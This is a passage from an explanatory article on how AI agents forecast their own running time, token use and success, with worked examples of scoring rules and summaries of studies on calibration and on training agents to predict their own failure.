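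In a later test on the same kind of task, Opus 5 and Sol forecast their own running time once from the task description alone, once with the documentation, and once after trying the program out. Neither became consistently more accurate with more information, and Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, got longer.

### Too many minutes but too few tokens

Agents that overestimate their running time can also underestimate how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues asked their eight models to inspect each software problem and predict how many tokens they would use to solve it. All eight underestimated, and the correlations between predicted and actual use were at most 0.39. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate at each step how much of a budget they still needed. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software problems and a simulated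 warehouse. The budget was measured in tokens for some tasks and in money, weeks and storage space for the warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates.

Across the studies by Garikaparthi and by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5's estimates were too high for seconds and too low for tokens. The tasks were very different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is enough to rule out treating optimism as a fixed trait of a model. Telling GPT-5 to expect the work to take more time and tokens than it seems would probably improve its token estimates and worsen its time estimates.

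The two errors may differ because they have separate causes. Almost everything written about how long programming takes describes people. The agents make some allowance for this, but it may be too small. In one of AgentTime's preliminary tests, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Token counts have no such human reference. An agent re-reads the whole record of its work at every step, and this re-reading accounts for most of the tokens it uses. Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates for the tokens that a model reads, as would be expected if agents think mainly about what they will write.

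### Scores that favour short or long estimates

Checking estimates against actual times doesn't settle the matter if the score itself prefers one direction. The most familiar score for durations is relative error:

relative error = |estimate − actual time| / actual time.

If a job takes 10 hours, an estimate of 5 hours has a relative error of 50% and an estimate of 20 hours has a relative error of 100%, though both are wrong by a factor of two. The relative error of an estimate that is too short can never exceed 100%, but there is no limit for one that is too long. Half of GPT-5's estimates in Garikaparthi's study had a relative error of at least 511%, whereas answering "zero seconds" to every question would have given a relative error of 100%.

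Relative error also gives forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Suppose a job is equally likely to take 5 hours or 20. For an estimate x between those values, the expected error is

½ × (x − 5)/5 + ½ × (20 − x)/20 = 0.075x.

Suppose a task is equally likely to take 5 or 20 hours, and an estimate is scored by its relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the actual time. The estimate with the lowest expected error is 5 hours, at 37.5%. An estimate of 12.5 hours, the average of the two, has an expected error of 94%. Relative error therefore favors low estimates of running time, much as mean absolute error favors low estimates of the probability of success on hard tasks, except that a low estimate of running time is optimistic.

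Dividing by the estimate instead of the actual time reverses the problem, because the 20-hour estimate then has an error of 50% and the 5-hour one an error of 100%. The miss factor that AgentTime uses treats the two equally, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero, and Fable gave two such estimates. Another solution is to divide the sum of the errors in hours by the total time the tasks took. This removes the reward for short estimates, but it gives long tasks most of the weight.

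Managers often use a simpler measure, the share of tasks finished within the estimate. Padding the estimates improves this score, just as padding budgets reduces the count of projects over budget. Sol scored highest of AgentTime's three agents, at 83%, although its forecasts were the least accurate. Fable scored lowest, at 63%.

### An estimate that should hold 80% of the time

A padded estimate can still be useful as a ceiling, such as a delivery date that the work should meet 80% of the time. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores such estimates. For a target of 80%,

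loss = 0.8 × (actual time − estimate) if the job runs over,

loss = 0.2 × (estimate − actual time) if it finishes early.

Each hour a job runs over the estimate adds 0.8 to the loss, and each hour it finishes early adds 0.2. Raising the estimate by an hour therefore adds 0.2 for every job that already fits within it and subtracts 0.8 for every job that still runs over. These changes cancel out when four jobs fit for every one that doesn't, so the loss is lowest when the estimate covers 80% of jobs. For other targets, the target replaces 0.8 and one minus the target replaces 0.2. With a target of 50%, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best estimate is the median.

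In an invented example, an agent does ten jobs that take 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 28 hours and gives the same estimate for all of them. The table compares four possible estimates.

| Estimate (hours) | Jobs finished within it | Average relative error | Average absolute error (hours) | Average 80% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 44% | 4.6 | 3.50 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 55% | 4.4 | 2.95 |
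| 10 | 80% | 123% | 6.0 | 2.40 |
| 28 | 100% | 480% | 20.0 | 4.00 |

The best estimate depends on the measure. Relative error is lowest at 4 hours, absolute error at 5.5 hours, and quantile loss anywhere from 9 to 12 hours. The share of jobs finished within the estimate is highest at 28 hours. A prompt that raised the agent's estimate from 5.5 hours to 10 would therefore count as a success or a failure depending on the measure, so the evaluator has to decide what the estimate is for before testing the prompt.

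An agent also gets a lower quantile loss if it can tell short jobs from long ones, an ability that the share of jobs finished on time doesn't measure. Suppose the agent knew how long each job would take and allowed 20% extra. Every job would finish within its estimate, exceeding the 80% target, but the average loss would be only 0.32, compared with 2.40 for the best single estimate. If Sol had offered its forecasts as 80% estimates and the evaluator had checked only how many held, they would have looked nearly perfect, because 83% did.

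A range such as "between 40,000 and 200,000 tokens" is a pair of quantile estimates. If the range should contain the result 90% of the time, its ends are the 5% and 95% estimates. Adding their quantile losses and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score, which is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so widening the range improves the score only if the wider range contains enough additional results.

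*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used this score for forecasts of token use. The 90% ranges that GPT-5.4 gave before starting contained the actual figure only 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model fitted to records of earlier runs contained it 82.0% of the time, and the statistical model's interval scores were 32% better on average over four stages of the work. But its single-figure forecasts before the start were slightly less accurate, by 2.2% on average, than those of the best rival method for each model and set of tasks. Their accuracy clearly improved only once the work was under way.

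Lin and colleagues used a different score to discourage padding. A range scores zero if it misses the result, and otherwise scores 1 minus its width divided by the result. This penalises very wide ranges, but it can also penalise honest ones. If a job is equally likely to need 5 units or 20, an agent that gives the range 5 to 20 can expect to score 0.125, if negative scores count as zero. An agent that names only one of the two figures, as though it were certain, can expect 0.5.

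## Forecasters and agents trained on outcomes

A forecaster who sees how past estimates turned out can learn about their own errors, for example that they are right less often than they claim. They can also learn about the cases, such as which features are associated with success. Both can make forecasts more accurate, but only learning about the cases helps the forecaster tell good cases from bad ones.

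Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, taught these lessons separately. Their 84 students knew little about art history. The students viewed slides of artworks and gave the probability, in steps of 10%, that each work came from the later of two periods. They judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and judged 100 more. Half the slides in each set were hard and half easy, based on how other students had done on them.

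An experimenter showed each of 29 students a calibration curve of their own first 100 answers and spent a few minutes advising them, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The table gives the results for the hard slides before and after. Overconfidence is average confidence in the favoured period minus the share of correct answers. Reliability and resolution are the terms of Murphy's decomposition.

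| | Own calibration curve | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

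Seeing their own calibration curve nearly halved the students' overconfidence but didn't help them recognise the periods. The lecture left students slightly more overconfident than before, yet they ended up with the best Brier score. A test that only checked whether confidence had fallen would have ranked the lecture last. Answering 50% for every slide would have scored 0.25, and only the lecture group beat that. (The calibration-curve group's reliability and resolution imply a final Brier score of about 0.264, not the published 0.259, but either figure is worse than 0.25.)

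On the easy slides, the calibration curve turned 4 points of overconfidence into 2 points of underconfidence. The lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, but the Brier score improved from 0.177 to 0.152. Students with no training improved almost as much, from 0.175 to 0.153, so the lecture's benefit is clear only for the hard slides.

The students who saw their curves became less overconfident mainly by keeping most of their answers between 30% and 70%. The lecture had presented the features of each period as firm rules, and Stone and Opel suggest that students reasonably assumed they had learned more than they had.

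The resolution figures are less reliable than they look. Each student's 50 slides were divided among up to 11 probabilities, so the success rates in these small groups differ by chance. A student who guessed at random and used nine different probabilities would get a resolution of about 0.04. The calibration-curve group may therefore have had lower resolution only because its students used fewer different probabilities. The 14-point rise in correct answers is better evidence that the lecture taught students something about art.

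Telling forecasters how well they discriminate may not improve their discrimination. Stone and Opel describe an earlier experiment in which people who forecast football results received feedback on their discrimination scores and did not improve on any measure. A general warning against optimism gives forecasters even less information, because it contains neither facts about the cases nor a measurement of their own errors.

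### Bias, information and noise

Forecasts can also improve by becoming less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The table lists five forecasters based on that example and their expected Brier scores.

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecast | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
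|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| The coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 36% | 0.200 |
| The coin is fair, and the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| The coin is fair, and the result of an unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |
| The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the result of the first toss | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |

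The false belief about the coin adds 0.012 to the error, while relying on the unrelated toss adds 0.0625. Lowering the average forecast can't help the forecaster who relies on the unrelated toss, because their average is already right. The forecaster in the last row is too optimistic on average, but does much better than the unbiased forecaster who has seen neither toss.

To separate these effects in real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity Z* that sums up all the evidence, with the event happening if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of the evidence, Z, and turns it into a probability. Then

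bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*,

information = covariance of Z and Z*,

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

Information is the variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest. Z* is scaled to have a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 to 1.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on using reference classes, averaging several predictions and avoiding errors such as overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone. At the end of each year, they named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the next year. Satopää and colleagues coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and mainly studied forecasts made 30 days before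 the outcome was known.

The tutorial partly taught forecasters to avoid bias, but it hardly reduced their bias. Among people working alone, the estimated bias was 0.46 without the tutorial and 0.45 with it. In teams, it was 0.42 without the tutorial and 0.40 with it. Changes happened about 19% of the time, but a forecaster with no information, no noise and a bias of either 0.46 or 0.45 would give them a 33% chance. Most of the improvement from the tutorial came from less noise, as did most of the improvement from teamwork and from superforecasting.

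Superforecasters had much less bias, at −0.09 compared with 0.22 for teams that had taken the tutorial. *Want better forecasting?*, a summary from Good Judgment, a company one of the researchers co-founded, adds that superforecasters also had more or better information. But the organisers chose them for their results, so these differences don't show what working together would do for other people.

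Noise in this sense can fall without any improvement in discrimination. In their simulations, Satopää and colleagues give a typical untrained forecaster an information value of 0.20 and a noise value of 1.00. Suppose this forecaster became more cautious and halved the distance of every reading from the average. Information would fall to 0.10 and noise to 0.20, an 80% reduction, but the readings would keep the same order, and the correlation between Z and Z* would stay at 0.18.

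Lower noise shows better discrimination only if information doesn't also fall. The tournament results probably reflect more than caution, because the model fitted the forecasts about as well when it assumed the compared groups had equal information.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer could ask a model for the same estimate several times and take the average, but any bias the answers share would remain.

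### When a lower estimate pays

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from their own failures when failing costs money. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short Python program for a task from BigCodeBench. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the program passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed, and the result stayed in the conversation. A declined contract earned nothing, and the model never learned whether it would have succeeded.

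Half of the contracts were solvable, and each model went through 512 different sequences. Average profit per contract was therefore

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract or declines every contract. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract, and one that chooses perfectly earns 50 cents.

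The models responded to experience in very different ways. The table compares two of them over the nine contracts.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of success | Fell somewhat, but stayed too high | Hardly changed |
| AUROC | Did not improve | Improved slightly |
| Contracts accepted | Fell to about half by the fifth | Hardly changed |
| Profit | Rose | Stayed near zero |

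The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, although their AUROC rose only slightly. Claude Opus 4, though larger, did worse than every Sonnet model. Several smaller models became worse at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Every model still gave an average estimate above 50% on the ninth contract.

These results are the strongest argument for simply lowering estimates. Sonnet 3.5 earned more without ranking the contracts any better, although GPT-4.1 ranked them slightly better and did not earn more. Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their estimates. For each amount of profit so far, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly predicted most decisions. The choices were roughly rational given the estimates, so the models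 accepted bad contracts mainly because their estimates were too high. Lowering the estimates can therefore improve decisions even if the ranking stays the same, much as raising the threshold did for the ten invented plans.

Under the profit formula, this defence fails for a model that cannot tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, because it accepts the same share of each and earns nothing, however low its estimates are. Sonnet 3.5 could already tell them apart to some extent, and it made use of that ability by accepting fewer contracts. Barkan and colleagues probably made discrimination easier than usual by choosing tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, which left out tasks of medium difficulty.

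As with the second batch of invented plans, caution costs money when most attempts would succeed. If 80% of the contracts were solvable, an agent that accepted all of them would earn an average of 60 cents per contract offered, while one that turned down half at random would earn only 30.

Removing all of the overconfidence could even reduce profit. For someone who cares only about average profit, the right threshold is 50%, but all the models required more than that. Barkan and colleagues treat this as risk aversion and work out how much each model values different amounts of money. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars and p is the threshold, a model at the threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining:

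p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 80%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −4, so it treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good. With accurate estimates and the same threshold, it would turn down a contract with a 70% chance of success, which is worth 40 cents on average, because overconfidence would no longer offset its caution.

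The high thresholds might instead come from models correcting for their own overestimates. A model could require a stated 80% because it treats that figure as closer to 50%. Its choices would look the same as those of a risk-averse model that used its estimates uncorrected. Barkan and colleagues accept that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions, although stated confidence predicted those decisions well.

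The improvement also can't be credited to experience alone, because the models had instructions to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat a failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and the same kind of feedback but hardly changed.

In a separate experiment, ten models re-estimated their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks, without learning the outcome of any task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Working through a task was less useful for correcting overconfidence than learning how earlier tasks had ended.

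### An agent rewarded for predicting its own failure

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the lessons lasted only as long as the conversation. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an attempt to make them permanent by training the model itself. Ashutosh Hathidara used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At each step the agent wrote its next action and its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was

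1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the squared error in the Brier score, so on its own it rewards honest estimates.

Hathidara first trained the agent offline on recordings of the untrained model's attempts, then tested it on other recordings. The table shows how well various signals separated steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

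| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Confidence before training, adjusted for both | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Confidence after training, adjusted for both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training improved AUROC in all three environments. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent.

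Step number predicts the outcome because failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 30. An agent that lowers its confidence at every step, on the same schedule in both attempts, has an AUROC of 0.92. In 135 of the 150 possible pairs of a step from the success and a step from the failure, the step from the failure comes later and so has lower confidence. Another 5 pairs tie and count as half. The agent gets this score without using any other information about how either attempt is going. Its falling confidence is reasonable, since longer attempts are more likely to fail, but counting steps doesn't require a trained model.

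The last two rows of the table show AUROC with this effect removed. Hathidara predicted each confidence figure from step number and output length, subtracted the prediction, and calculated AUROC from what was left. The trained agent still scored well above 0.5 and the untrained agent didn't, so training did add information to the confidence figures beyond step number and output length.

Part of the gain came from the agent learning to state its confidence at all. The untrained agent often omitted it, and the evaluation counted each omission as 50%. On the steps where the untrained agent did state its confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. Measured from those starting points, AUROC improved by 0.07 in ALFWorld and 0.10 in TextWorld, rather than 0.16 and 0.14. The WebShop result is less certain because the recordings contained only about 20 successes.

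Before training, the model's token entropy was also a better signal than its stated confidence. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and it is low when the model strongly favours one. Ranking steps by low entropy gave an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop, or 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810 after adjustment for step number and output length. Compared with the adjusted figures, the trained agent's stated confidence was better than the untrained model's entropy in TextWorld, about equal in WebShop and worse in ALFWorld.

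The choice of scoring rule made little difference to the ranking. In another set of WebShop tests, rewarding the agent with the Brier score gave an AUROC of 0.864, and rewarding it with absolute error, an improper scoring rule, gave 0.839, with overlapping margins of error. Absolute error may still be an unsafe reward, because AUROC doesn't measure whether it pushed the estimates too far towards 0% or 100%.

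### Calibration in live training

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the confidence reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent still completed about 20% of its attempts.

Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failures lasted much longer. Predicting this base rate at every step would have given a lower ECE than the trained agents achieved and a Brier score in the same range, so the improvement over all steps doesn't show that the agents had learned anything about individual attempts.

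The first three steps give a fairer comparison, because nearly every attempt gets that far. About 20% of those steps came from successful attempts, so always predicting that base rate would have scored about 0.16. The agents scored 0.229 before training and between 0.137 and 0.157 after it. Most of this improvement also came from learning the base rate, but a small part did not.

All four rewards included a small extra term to control how the estimates were spread, and in at least one case it made the reward improper. That version added 0.4 × c × (1 − c), which is highest when the agent says 50%. If the true chance of success is q, the expected reward is then highest at

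c = (q + 0.2) / 1.4.

When the true chance is 5%, the reward is highest for a report of 18%. The agent trained on this reward gave an average confidence of 16%, so much of its remaining overconfidence may have come from the reward.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Even when step number plays no part, an agent can get a good AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard or by recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. Measuring these two abilities separately requires several attempts at each task.

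Between-task AUROC replaces the agent's confidence on each attempt with its average confidence on that task, then compares successes with failures. It measures only whether the agent is more confident on tasks where it succeeds more often. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and averages the result over tasks. It can use only tasks on which the agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

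Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard one. It always reports 80% confidence on the easy task and 20% on the hard one. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.83, but its within-task AUROC is 0.5, because it reports the same confidence for every attempt at a given task. These estimates would help someone decide which task to give the agent, but not when to stop a failing attempt.

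The next table gives the results for the first three steps in ALFWorld. The format-only agent had the same training, except that its reward depended only on success and on writing the confidence figure in the correct format, not on the figure's accuracy.

| AUROC | Untrained | Format-only | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| All comparisons, first step only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
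| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within tasks | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

All four rewards improved the overall AUROC. Step number can't explain the gains, because it has an AUROC of 0.5 over such a short window. The clearest change was on the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. The untrained agent's confidence reflected how hard a task was only after some feedback from the environment, while the trained agents' confidence partly reflected it from the start.

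The evidence on attempts is much weaker. Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test before the experiment, and none of the four rewards improved it significantly. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, AUROC fell by between 0.03 and 0.09. Each comparison covered only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest gain or loss is still possible. The agent trained with one of the rewards beat the format-only agent by 0.13, but on only five tasks. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

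The abstract mentions some early within-task signal in TextWorld, where this measure improved by 0.07 over the first three steps on the tasks that allowed a comparison. But across all the tasks with mixed results, it was 0.476 before training and 0.506 after, neither distinguishable from guessing. The format-only agent scored 0.517.

The training could help someone who wants to let the agent continue only when it is unusually confident. Of the 10% of early steps on which the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The training did not improve the choice of which tasks to attempt. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks on which its early confidence was highest, it would have succeeded on 36% of attempts before training and on 35% or 36% afterwards.
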